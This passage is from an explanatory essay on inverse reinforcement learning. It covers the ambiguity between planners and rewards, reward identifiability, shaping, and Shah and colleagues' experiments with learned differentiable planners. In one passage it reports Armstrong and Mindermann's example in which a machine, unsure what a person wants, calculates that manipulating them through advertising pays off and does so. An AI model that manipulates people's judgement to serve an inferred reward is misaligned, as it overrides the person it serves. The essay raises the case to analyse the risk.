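These arguments show that a sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture is about whether it is more complex than the alternatives. Human behaviour is also very complex. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the walker's turns on a million maps stores two rewards and searches two steps ahead. The program for the indifferent pair would then contain this search plus the wrapper, so it would be slightly longer. Both propositions would hold, and Occam's razor would still favour the sensible pair. The long search for a simple procedure is also weak evidence, because the right program could be the shortest and still be far too long to find.

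A better argument for the conjecture is that a sensible pair determines how much the person loses through mistakes in every state, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs both the policy and those losses. If no short calculation yields the losses from the policy, the sensible pair must be longer than the policy. The submitted version of the paper stated this as a formal assumption. The NIPS reviewer first called the assumption strong and unjustified, then found the explanation for it convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version has the conjecture instead. The assumption is plausible for people, but it fails for the imagined walker, whose shortest program already contains the rewards and the horizon needed to calculate the losses. Whether people resemble that walker is still an open question.

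The mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If the mirror image took ten more bits to describe than the sensible pair, a prior that halves with each extra bit would favour the sensible pair by 1,024 to 1. But Proposition 8 limits only the size of the difference, not which pair is shorter. In another reasonable language the mirror image might be shorter, so the prior would favour it, and no observation would correct the error.

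We can do the same thing to physics, replacing the real laws and initial conditions with an empty universe and a single law that lists every event in history, but physicists don't worry about this. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives one reason, which is that if two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which we use. But two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can require a machine to do opposite things. Physicists also want to know what would have happened under different conditions, and the list of events would give them bad answers, but they can often test such answers by experiment. The ambiguity about a person's reward remains even if we know their complete policy, which already contains the results of every behavioural experiment on them.

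### Other ways to measure simplicity

The results depend on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair requires an enormous program. Occam's razor would work in that language, but the designer would already need to know the sensible pair. The language also wouldn't be $c$-reasonable for any small $c$, because reversing the signs would turn a one-character program into an enormous one. Defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

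Penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work either, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a simple rule could split the states into two groups, with the indifferent pair used in one and the greedy pair in the other. For example, the walker would want nothing on weekdays, and at weekends would want to do exactly what they do. Adjusting the rule could divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion. They don't prove that such a hybrid is simpler than the sensible pair, only that there is no reason to expect it to be more complex.

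A measure could also count running time. The greedy planner has to compare every action with the policy to find the best one, so it runs the policy once for each action. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding either the running time or its logarithm to the program length. The indifferent pair does well on both measures because it runs the policy once and ignores the reward. The greedy pair also does well if its planner can read the reward function's source code. The planner then recognises code of the form "1 for agreeing with this policy", runs the policy once and returns the result. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of these results.

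Practical learning methods use regularisation, which penalises a model for properties such as large numerical weights, rather than any of these measures. In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah says that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to regularisation in general, although he finds it suggestive. A neural network might therefore avoid the degenerate pairs, but only experiments can show whether it does.

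### Does it matter in practice?

A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that obvious facts are enough to rule out the absurd planner-reward pairs. That morning the commenter had picked up a knife in the kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seemed a good reason to reject any reward function that favours stabbing. Armstrong replied that rejecting particular reward functions is easy, but there are so many wrong ones that excluding them all would amount to writing the right one by hand. The commenter answered that each test removes a large share of the candidates at once.

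The commenter has a point about the numbers, since 20 tests that each removed half of the remaining candidates would leave about one in a million. But observing behaviour doesn't provide such tests. A person who wants to be stabbed and always does the opposite of what they want would also have made the sandwich. The commenter rejects this explanation because they know what they wanted, and an observer who adopts their view makes what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Armstrong and the commenter didn't reach agreement. Armstrong wanted to see the obvious constraints written out before trusting them, and said he aimed to make inverse reinforcement learning work, not to abandon it.

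Two ordinary explanations can also fit the same behaviour equally well. The walker may like home better but be unable to plan more than two steps ahead, or may plan perfectly but get no pleasure from arriving anywhere after more than two steps. Both explanations predict the same choice on any map with a single fork, and each adds one two-step limit to a standard model. Taking the walker home gains 3.69 if the first explanation is right and loses 3.6 if the second is. A machine couldn't tell which is right by ruling out strange reward functions.

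Armstrong gives a similar example of a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing a different button. The outsider may have forced the agent to act against its wishes, freed it to do what it always wanted, or changed what it enjoys. All three explanations fit the agent's complete program.

Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that the choice between such explanations can give a machine a reason to manipulate people. Suppose the walker plans exactly and, if left alone, would go home, for a value of 7.29. A machine could use advertising to make the walker act as though the café were worth 1,000. The machine assigns a 99% probability to the advertising overriding the walker's judgement and 1% to the new taste being genuine. The expected value of advertising is 0.01 × 900 + 0.99 × 3.6, or about 12.6, which is more than 7.29, so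 the machine advertises. Armstrong and Mindermann cap rewards at 1, which rules out numbers this extreme, but they think it very plausible that manipulation would still have the higher expected value.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act well, and makes only the mild assumption that their average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. From this, an observer can generally infer which action the learner prefers in each state, but not how the other actions compare. Assuming Boltzmann choice instead puts a limit on the error in the inferred reward function, and that limit depends on how often the learner visits each state. But a Boltzmann learner has to estimate action values perfectly, and the paper concedes that people don't. The two-step walker doesn't meet even the milder assumption, because they lose 3.69 at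 the fork on the hundredth evening, as they did on the first.

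## Which rewards can be identified when the planner is unknown?

Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, so an observer has to assume something about the planner to learn anything about the reward. The assumption can be partial. An observer might be unsure how noisy a person's choices are, or how steeply the person discounts, but still be confident that the person takes the better option more often than the worse one. What the observer can learn about the reward then depends on which planners are still possible.

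Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of planners that the observer considers possible. The identified set contains every reward function that at least one of these planners turns into the observed policy:

$$\mathcal{I}(\pi) = \{\, r : D(w, r) = \pi \ \text{for some } D \in \mathcal{D} \,\}$$

This definition already uses the complete policy, so observing the agent for longer in the same environment can't shrink the set. Allowing more planners can only enlarge it.

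### What a known planner leaves open

In the simplest case there is only one possible planner. Suppose the observer knows that the walker is a Boltzmann planner with noise level 1 and a discount of 0.9, and sees the walker go to the café on 2.4% of evenings. The logarithm of the ratio of two action probabilities, times the noise level, gives the gap between the two action values:

$$\sigma \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

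At the fork, the gap is 3.69 in favour of home. The observer learns nothing about the size of either value, because adding the same amount to every action value in a state leaves the gaps unchanged.

In terms of rewards, this freedom is called potential shaping. Pick any number $h(s)$ for each state and replace the reward function $r$ by

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

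In the Bellman equation, this lowers every action value in state $s$ by $h(s)$. The values in the next state also fall, by $h(s')$, but the middle term adds that amount back. All the action values in a state shift by the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change.

For example, let $h$ be −10 at the first street corner on the way home and zero everywhere else. This lowers the reward for turning towards home by 9 and raises the reward for leaving the corner by 10, which is worth 9 at the fork. On this map the two changes cancel, so the walker behaves as before. But if the shortcut opens, the same turn leads straight home, and the walker loses the 9 without reaching the corner to gain the 10. The road home is then worth 9 − 9 = 0 against 3.6 for the café, so the altered reward function predicts that the walker will go to the café on 97% of evenings, whereas the real walker would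 go on fewer than 1%.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that nothing except shaping is left open when the person is a maximum causal entropy planner with known noise and discount. For any choice of state values $v$, exactly one reward function produces the policy:

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

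The reward function has one free number per state. With 4 states and 2 actions, there are 8 rewards, one for each state-action pair. The policy supplies only 4 independent numbers, because the two action probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves 4 free numbers in the reward function.

Rawat and Rust count the unknowns for an observer who doesn't know the discount or the person's beliefs either. With 4 states and 2 actions, there are 37 unknowns: the discount, 32 transition probabilities, and the 4 rewards that remain after fixing the reward of one action in each state. The policy still provides only 4 numbers. Requiring the transition probabilities to add up to one reduces the unknowns to 29, which is still far more than 4. The count also assumes that the planner's form is known.

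### A perfect fit from the policy itself

Setting all the state values in that formula to zero leaves the reward function $\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which anyone can compute from the policy without planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses it as a starting point for better estimates. At the fork, this reward function gives −3.71 for turning towards the café, −0.02 for turning towards home, and 0 for arriving at either. It reproduces the walker's policy exactly, but it is only the behavioural clone with a logarithm applied, so it fails as the clone does when the shortcut opens.

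The observer can still use this estimate to compare policies. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so any reward function in the identified set gives the correct difference in value between two policies, as long as the map and the discount stay the same. In the example, the estimated loss from a trip to the café is 3.71 − 0.02 = 3.69, which is correct, but only because the observer assumed the right planner.

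### Anchors and second environments

The observer needs other information to narrow the set to one reward function. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state, such as setting the reward for "do nothing" to zero. Fixing the rewards of these anchor actions supplies exactly as many numbers as the policy leaves undetermined. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives the wrong reward function even though the fit is perfect. Suppose the observer sets the reward to zero for turning towards the café and for every place where the walker has no choice. The whole gap of 3.69 then becomes a reward for turning towards home, as though the walker enjoyed the turn and didn't care about getting home.

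An anchor can also come from data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lets the observer fix the average reward over all actions in a state instead of that of one action. In medicine, a separate set of records might show the average outcome of standard care for each kind of patient. This works because the records measure outcomes directly, so the observer doesn't have to infer them from doctors' choices.

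Another option is to watch the person in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments with the same reward function but different transition probabilities, or different known discounts, usually determine the reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails. A false reward function fits both environments only if shaping can turn the true reward function into the false one in each environment. This requires two sets of potentials, one for each environment, that together satisfy an equation for every state and action. If the actions have varied enough effects, only constant potentials satisfy it. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward.

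A single environment can be enough to identify the reward if the task has a known end. People choose differently when fewer steps remain, so each time step provides some of the information that a new environment would. Cao and colleagues show that this can determine the reward function up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time. For instance, if every action has a certain outcome and the person can either stay at the start or reach any other state within five steps, a task of six steps is long enough. If the reward may change, it is again ambiguous at every time step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) respond by choosing the reward function that changes as few times as possible. This may well be a sensible assumption about people, but it can't be inferred from the policy.

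### Two forks

All these results assume a known planner. Now suppose the planner is unknown. Let the café give reward $x$ and home give reward $y$, and suppose the observer knows that nothing else carries a reward, which rules out shaping. At the fork, the discounted values of the café and home are $0.9x$ and $0.729y$.

An exact planner who always goes home reveals only that $0.729y$ is at least $0.9x$, which leaves a half-plane of possible rewards $(x, y)$. A Boltzmann planner with a known noise level of 1 who goes to the café on 2.4% of evenings reveals more, because $0.729y - 0.9x$ must equal 3.69. This leaves a line, which contains the true rewards $(4, 10)$ but also others such as $(0, 5.06)$. If the planner might ignore rewards, any point in the plane is possible.

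The line is enough for some predictions. If both roads become one step longer, the gap shrinks to 0.9 × 3.69 = 3.32 everywhere on the line, so the observer can predict that the café will be chosen on 3.5% of evenings without knowing what either place is worth. Rawat and Rust cite work in economics that finds classes of such predictions. The effect of the shortcut can't be predicted this way, because the shortcut changes the length of only one road.

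Now the observer watches the same Boltzmann walker at a second fork, where the café is still one step away but home is four. The gap there is 2.961, and the walker goes to the café on 4.9% of evenings. For an unknown noise level $\sigma$, the two forks give

$$0.729\,y - 0.9\,x = 3.69\,\sigma \qquad\qquad 0.6561\,y - 0.9\,x = 2.961\,\sigma$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $0.0729y = 0.729\sigma$, so $y = 10\sigma$ and $x = 4\sigma$. If the noise level is 1, the rewards are 4 and 10. If the observer knows only that the noise level is positive, the café is worth 0.4 times as much as home, which is enough for a machine to choose between them. A negative noise level describes a walker who takes the worse option more often. If the observer can't rule that out, rewards of −4 and −10 also fit.

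If the discount is also unknown, the ratio depends on it:

$$\frac{x}{y} = \gamma^2 \left[\, 1 - 5.06\,(1-\gamma) \,\right]$$

Assuming a discount of 0.9 gives the correct reward ratio, 0.4, while assuming 0.85 gives 0.17 and assuming 0.95 gives 0.67. With a noise level of 1, the rewards are about 1.4 and 7.9 at a discount of 0.85 and about 11.5 and 17.0 at 0.95, and each pair fits both forks perfectly.

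| What the observer knows about the Boltzmann planner | Rewards left after one fork | Rewards left after two forks |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level and discount | A line | One point: 4 and 10 |
| Discount, and that the noise level is positive | A half-plane | Café worth 0.4 times home, both positive |
| Discount only | Everything except an exact tie | Café worth 0.4 times home, both positive or both negative |
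| Positive noise level, discount between 0.85 and 0.95 | A slightly larger half-plane | Café worth between 0.17 and 0.67 times home |

A third fork, with home five steps away, lets the observer work out the discount. Moving home from three steps to four lowers the logarithm of the odds by 0.729, and moving it from four to five lowers it by 0.656. The second drop is 0.9 times the first, so the discount is 0.9. The observer can therefore work out a few unknown numbers in the planner by watching a few more environments, but still has to rule out by assumption the mirror image and planners that ignore rewards.

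All of this assumes that the observer knows the exact probabilities. If the observer has to estimate them from counts, the two forks are too similar to give a precise answer, which is the problem of nearly identical environments again. Even if the observer knows the noise level and the discount and watches 1,000 evenings at each fork, the estimate of home's worth has a standard error of about 3.5.

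### Discounts that change with the delay

The third fork helps only if the discount is the same at every step. If the walker may give a reward $n$ steps away any weight, each new fork that puts home further away adds one equation and one new unknown. Moving the café as well solves this by revealing the ratio of the two rewards. Moving home from three steps away to four lowers the log odds of going there by 0.729, and moving the café by the same amount lowers its log odds by 0.2916. The café's reward is therefore 0.4 times home's, whatever the shape of the discounting, because the extra step reduces the discounted value of both places by the same fraction.

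That works because the walker chooses only once. With more than one choice, people who discount hyperbolically can change their minds along the way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results one step after that has a reward of 30. The person divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1+t$. From home, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person leaves. Only a constant discount rules out reversals like this.

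When a person's preferences reverse, the best policy isn't obvious. The person could stick to the plan, abandon it at the gym, or foresee the reversal and never buy the membership. Skalse and Abate define three planners to cover these possibilities. They prove that even when the observer knows the planner, observing the person in one environment generally isn't enough to determine which policy is optimal for them.

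The gym example shows how this can happen. If the person makes a new plan in each state and chooses with a noise level of 1, they buy the membership 73% of the time and, once at the gym, exercise 27% of the time. Someone who gets a reward of 1 from owning a membership, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards would behave identically. Judged from home, the first person does best by buying and exercising, while the second does best by buying and then leaving. This could not happen with a constant discount, because exercise with a negative value at the gym would also have a negative value from home.

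Another environment can still distinguish the two people, such as one where they are offered a free class tomorrow that they can't cancel once they accept. The class is worth 2 to the first person and −0.5 to the second, so the first would usually accept and the second would usually decline.

### Several people with the same reward

An observer can also watch several people in the same environment, rather than one person in several. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) assume that experts share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. One of their examples is intensive care, where some teams take patients off ventilators sooner than others.

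For maximum causal entropy planners, they show that if the assumed discounts are wrong, either no reward function reproduces all the experts' policies, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be the wrong one. The two forks are similar because each assumed discount gives one ratio, and the fit doesn't show which is right. In experiments by Yao and colleagues with more than two experts, a reward function could fit only for a small range of discounts. Rawat and Rust cite this as showing that several experts identify both the rewards and the discounts, but it is an observation from particular test problems, not a general proof.

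With exact planners, a simple extension of Ng and Russell's original method can also fail by giving the same discount to two experts who behave differently. Only a tie between their actions can then explain the difference. Yao and colleagues avoid this by requiring each expert's own choice to be strictly better than another expert's in at least one state.

The results of this method depend heavily on the assumption that doctors share a reward function. A doctor who takes patients off ventilators early may be impatient for results, or may worry more about the harm of long ventilation. This method would classify both as impatience, even though the second is a difference in what doctors want rather than in how they plan.

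### Demonstrators who make mistakes

An observer can also avoid describing the planner at all. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. A demonstrator's feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the loss stays within that limit. With several demonstrators, the observer keeps the reward functions common to all their sets.

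If the café is worth 4 to the two-step walker who always goes there, an observer who allows no loss concludes that home is worth at most 4.94, as before. Allowing a loss of up to 3.69 raises this maximum to 10, which puts the true value just inside the set. Allowing a loss of up to 1 raises it only to 6.3, which excludes the true value.

Adding a demonstrator never makes the joint set larger, and it can rule out many reward functions if the new demonstrator spends time in states that no one else visited and can't be losing much there. Reward functions that put all the value in the states the others visited would make the new demonstrator's loss too large. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that with enough variety of this kind, the best policy is close to optimal under every reward function left in the set, even if no demonstrator comes near that policy. They also construct data on which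 a maximum entropy method and a ranking method keep a fixed error while the bound on their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small. However, a constant reward function always stays in the set because no demonstrator can lose anything under it, so they need a further rule for choosing a useful member.

The main difficulty is setting the limits. Behaviour doesn't show how much a person loses through mistakes, so each limit is a normative assumption, and the proofs assume that none of the limits excludes the true reward function. Still, someone who knows the task may be able to give a rough limit, which is a much weaker assumption than a complete planner.

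*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives a simple method for finding the best action when the learner's average loss shrinks towards zero. In each state, the method assigns all the reward to the action the learner last took there. This is the reward function from the greedy pair, updated after every step. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the total loss from following it exceeds the bound on the learner's own loss by at most the number of states. The degenerate reward function is good enough here because the learner eventually stops making serious mistakes.

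For a Boltzmann learner with only one state, the method counts how often the learner has taken each action and finds the rewards that would make a Boltzmann planner choose with those frequencies. The learner's early errors matter less as more actions are recorded. The method gives a single answer only if the sum of the rewards over all actions is also known.

### What a known bias can reveal

Chan and colleagues found that a planner's mistakes can also make the observer's task easier. Suppose home is worth 10 and the observer wants to know whether the café is worth 4 or −4. An exact planner goes home in both cases, so the observer can't tell which value is right. A two-step planner without noise goes to the café if it is worth 4 and avoids it if it is worth −4. An observer who knows about the short horizon can therefore learn the café's value from one evening of behavior.

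Chan and colleagues measure this with mutual information, the amount by which seeing the policy reduces the observer's uncertainty about the reward. They prove that in some environments an exact planner's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while some irrational planner's policy reveals it completely. They prove the same for Boltzmann planners. A Boltzmann planner's choice probabilities vary with the size of the gap between two values, whereas an exact planner's choice depends only on which value is larger. This is why one fork gave a half-plane for the exact planner and a line for the Boltzmann planner.

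They also ran simulations in 20 random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. For every type of bias except one, at least one strength of the bias made the reward easier to infer than exact planning did. The exception was a distortion of gains and losses based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risk. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. A known bias can therefore make the reward easier to infer, but the simulations don't show that the biases people actually have do so.

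In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four reward functions, which differed partly in how much weight they put on speed. With a seven-step planning horizon, the driver merged between two other cars whatever the reward function, so the observer learned almost nothing about it. With a three-step horizon, a driver whose reward function put enough weight on speed went off the road to overtake, while drivers with the other reward functions still merged. Seeing which of these the driver did reduced the observer's uncertainty from two bits to about one.

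The observer in these tests knew the planner exactly. When the observer instead assumed a Boltzmann planner, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or mistook a short horizon for a steep discount, usually did better than one that assumed a Boltzmann planner.

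## Can a neural network learn the planner and the reward?

The observers at the fork had to decide in advance what could be wrong with the walker's planning, such as a short horizon or a steep discount. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid that decision by using a neural network as the planner and learning the walker's errors through training. The network has to work out a plan from a map and a set of rewards. It also has to be differentiable, meaning that we can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would affect its output.

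### The value iteration network

*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a network of this kind, built for a different purpose. Ordinary image-processing networks learned to navigate the grid maps in their training data but did much worse on new maps, so Tamar and colleagues put the repeated Bellman update into the network itself.

On a grid, a step leads only to a neighbouring square, so updating a square's value requires only the values around it. Image-processing networks already do this kind of calculation. They slide a small filter of weights across an image and replace each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, an operation called convolution. A value iteration network uses convolution to plan:

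1. It starts from a reward map, an image with one number per square.
2. It applies one filter per action, which gives an image of that action's value in every square.
3. In each square it keeps the highest of the action values, which gives an image of state values.
4. It puts this image next to the reward map and repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, with the same filters each time.

A last layer turns the action values in the person's current square into action probabilities. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) writes round $k$ as

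$$Q_a^{(k)}(s) = \sum_{\delta} \left( W^{R}_{a,\delta}\, r(s+\delta) + W^{V}_{a,\delta}\, V^{(k-1)}(s+\delta) \right), \qquad V^{(k)}(s) = \max_a Q_a^{(k)}(s)$$

where $\delta$ runs over the neighbouring squares and the square itself, and the two sets of weights $W$ are the filter for action $a$.

The fork example can be laid out as a row of five squares: the café, the fork, two street corners and home. The reward map is (4, 0, 0, 0, 10). The filter for stepping right adds a square's reward to 0.9 times the value of the square on its right, and the filter for stepping left does the same with the square on its left. If the walk stops at both ends, the second round gives (4, 3.6, 0, 9, 10), the third (4, 3.6, 8.1, 9, 10) and the fourth (4, 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10), as in the calculation by hand.

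A filter can't express stopping at the ends, because it applies the same weights in every square. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that this makes the transition probabilities the same everywhere on the grid. Walls pose the same problem, since a step into a wall leads nowhere. Tamar and colleagues found that their network worked around this by learning a very negative reward for obstacles, so its plans avoided them.

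They trained the network on optimal paths and tested it on new maps. On the largest grids, 28 × 28, it reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% and 76.6% for two ordinary networks. All three predicted single steps about equally well, so the ordinary networks must have made their errors at steps where a mistake ruined the whole path. Using the same filters in every round also helped when data were scarce. With a fifth of the training data on 16 × 16 grids, the success rate was 98.2%, compared with 91.9% for a version with separate filters for each round.

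The network can model biased people because its learned filters don't have to be accurate. Suppose a step north slips sideways one time in five, equally often to either side, and the discount factor is 0.95. An accurate filter for "north" then gives a weight of 0.76 to the value of the square ahead and 0.095 to each of the squares beside it. A filter for someone who underestimates the risk of slipping has more weight ahead and less at the sides, and a filter for someone impatient has smaller weights everywhere. The network can only approximate some other biases. Hyperbolic discounting needs a different factor at each delay, but the network applies the same filter in every round. A short horizon means fewer rounds, but the designer fixes the number of rounds before training.

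### Fitting the planner, then fitting the reward

Let $f_\theta(w, r)$ be the policy that a network with weights $\theta$ returns for the world model $w$ and the reward function $r$, and let $\pi_i$ be the person's policy in task $i$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives high probabilities to the actions that the person takes. Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps, and Shah and colleagues use it in two ways. If they know the rewards, they adjust the weights:

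$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(w_i, r_i),\, \pi_i\big)$$

If they have a planner but don't know the reward, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the reward:

$$\hat r_i = \arg\min_{r} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(w_i, r),\, \pi_i\big)$$

Researchers use the second operation on image classifiers as well, changing the pixels of an image until the network gives it a chosen label.

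The fork shows both operations with a planner whose only adjustable weight is the discount. The walker has a true discount of 0.5 and chooses with a noise level of 1. The café is worth 4 and home is worth 10, so the walker goes to the café on 68% of evenings. Training starts at a discount of 0.9, where the planner predicts 2.4%. Lowering the discount improves the prediction, so gradient descent lowers it until it reaches 0.5, where the prediction matches the walker's 68%.

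In the next town, the map is the same and the café is again worth 4, but the value of home is unknown. The walker chooses each place half the time. Holding the learned discount at 0.5 and adjusting the reward gives home a value of 16, which accounts for the walker's impatience. A planner with a discount of 0.9 would have given 4.94.

The identification problem remains for both operations. In the first town, a discount of about 0.21 fits as well as 0.5 does, but it predicts that 22% of trips will be to the café after the shortcut opens, instead of 5%. Training therefore needs a variety of maps. In the second town, if the café's worth were also unknown, a worth of zero for both places would fit perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero wouldn't move.

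### Two sets of assumptions

A large network could learn almost any planner, including the degenerate ones, so Shah and colleagues add assumptions. They assume throughout that the person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. One set of weights then has to account for thousands of tasks, and a penalty on large weights favours simple planners. They call the assumption of a shared planner strong, because people may have rules of thumb that apply only to certain tasks. It also doesn't rule out the mirror image, in which the planner and the reward are both reversed and the behaviour stays the same.

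Their first algorithm also assumes that the observer knows the person's reward function in some tasks. It fits the planner to those tasks, then holds the planner fixed and infers the rewards in the other tasks. The known rewards rule out a planner whose output doesn't depend on the reward, as long as the person behaves differently when the rewards differ. They also rule out a planner that reverses the sign of the reward, because the observer supplies the rewards with the right sign.

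The second algorithm has no known rewards and assumes instead that the person is close to optimal. It works in three stages:

1. Simulate an optimal agent on random grids with random rewards, and fit the planner to its behaviour.
2. Hold that planner fixed and infer a first estimate of the person's rewards.
3. Starting from this planner and these rewards, adjust both together to fit the person's behaviour.

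Nothing in the third stage penalises a planner for moving away from optimality, so the method relies on gradient descent ending up near where it started. This could keep it away from the mirror image. Suppose the planner has a weight that multiplies every reward, equal to 1 in the true planner and −1 in its mirror image. To get from one to the other in small steps, the weight has to pass through zero, where the planner ignores the rewards and predicts badly. Gradient descent doesn't usually take steps that make the fit worse. In a large network there could be other routes to the mirror image, and Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, has said that he has no compelling explanation for why training didn't find one.

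### What the experiments found

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated people in random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. They used six kinds of demonstrator: an optimal one, one with a short horizon, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, and two that misjudged the chance of slipping. Each kind had a version that always took the action it rated highest and a version with Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve demonstrators. Each demonstrator provided 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. The first algorithm received the rewards for 7,000 of these grids and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. The second received no rewards, but it simulated 7,000 policies of an optimal agent to use alongside the demonstrations.

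To score an inferred reward function, they planned optimally for it and measured the true reward the resulting policy collected, as a percentage of the maximum. They averaged scores over ten random seeds. For comparison, they trained the same network on the behaviour of a simulated optimal or Boltzmann agent, then used it to infer rewards without further adjustment. This amounts to assuming a standard planner.

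The last column below gives their averages. The other two columns average their results for the six demonstrators without noise and the six with it.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann noise | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
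| Planner and rewards learned jointly from an optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| The same without the optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, assuming optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

As Shah and colleagues hypothesized, both learning algorithms do better on average than either standard assumption. But most of the advantage comes from learning whether the demonstrator is noisy. An observer who knew only this, and chose between the two standard assumptions accordingly, would average 85.7%. Joint training improves on this by less than one point, and the algorithm that uses known rewards improves on it by about four.

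Nearly all of those four points come from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. On these, the planner learned from known rewards scores 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the Boltzmann assumption. On the other ten demonstrators, the learned planner averages 87.7% and the better standard assumption averages 87.6%. So there is good evidence that the network can learn one kind of systematic bias when the demonstrator is also noisy, but hardly any evidence that learning the other biases improves its results.

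The scoring may hide some of the benefit of learning the planner. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works for many noiseless demonstrators because they eventually reach the best square even when biased. An agent that knows where that square is can go there and stay, collecting nearly the maximum reward. Misreading the bias could do more harm in a task where the whole reward function mattered.

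The algorithm with known rewards doesn't always score higher than joint training, although it has more information. For the noisy demonstrator that underestimated slips, it scores 79.2% and joint training scores 86.3%. Shah and colleagues attribute such cases to joint training's optimal start, which helps because most of their demonstrators were close to optimal. Without that start, joint training recovers almost nothing. Alternating between fitting the planner and fitting the rewards, rather than adjusting both at once, scores 85.0% with the optimal start and −3.9% without it.

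### Does the approximation cost more than learning gains?

Shah and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a differentiable network. To measure this loss, they used an exact planner that gradients can pass through. They replaced the maximum that ordinary value iteration takes in every round with the soft maximum from the maximum causal entropy planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, inferring rewards through this planner recovered 98.1% of the maximum.

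They compare this with 86.9% for the algorithm with known rewards and 86.2% for the one without. The second number seems to be a mistake. In the paper's full table, 86.2% is for the version that alternates between training the planner and the rewards, while joint training, which is how they define the algorithm, has 88.5%. Using 88.5% narrows the gap from 11.9 points to 9.6 and doesn't affect the argument.

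The exact planner and the network trained on optimal behaviour make the same assumption about the demonstrator, so the difference between their scores shows how much is lost by approximating the planner. On the six demonstrators without noise, the difference is about nine points (95.8% against 86.6%). Learning the planner from known rewards gains nothing on these demonstrators, so the abstract's conclusion is correct for them. The exact planner beats the learned one on all five biased demonstrators in this group, although its assumption is false for all five. For the demonstrator that underestimates slips, the exact planner scores 97.5% and the learned one 82.1%.

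The result reverses when the demonstrators are noisy. The exact planner scores 8.7% on the Boltzmann demonstrator and 48.1% on the noisy group as a whole. The network that assumes optimality scores about the same, 8.5% and 47.4%, so the low scores come from assuming optimality, not from how the planner computes. To settle the question for noisy demonstrators, the table would need an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise, which it doesn't include. If exact planning added nine points there too, that planner would score about 94%, only slightly more than the learned planner's 92.5%, and "dwarfed" would be too strong a word.

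Part of the loss may come from the size of the network. Shah and colleagues used ten rounds of updates on 14 × 14 grids. If the filters are 3 × 3, as in the original design, each round carries a value one square further, so the network can't take into account rewards much more than ten steps away. Tamar and colleagues used 20 rounds for reinforcement learning on 16 × 16 grids.

Adding rounds makes training harder, because the usual way to compute the gradient goes back through every round. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) avoids this by using the fact that the values stop changing once the updates have converged. If $f$ is one round of updates and $v$ the final values, then $v = f(v, r)$, and differentiating both sides gives

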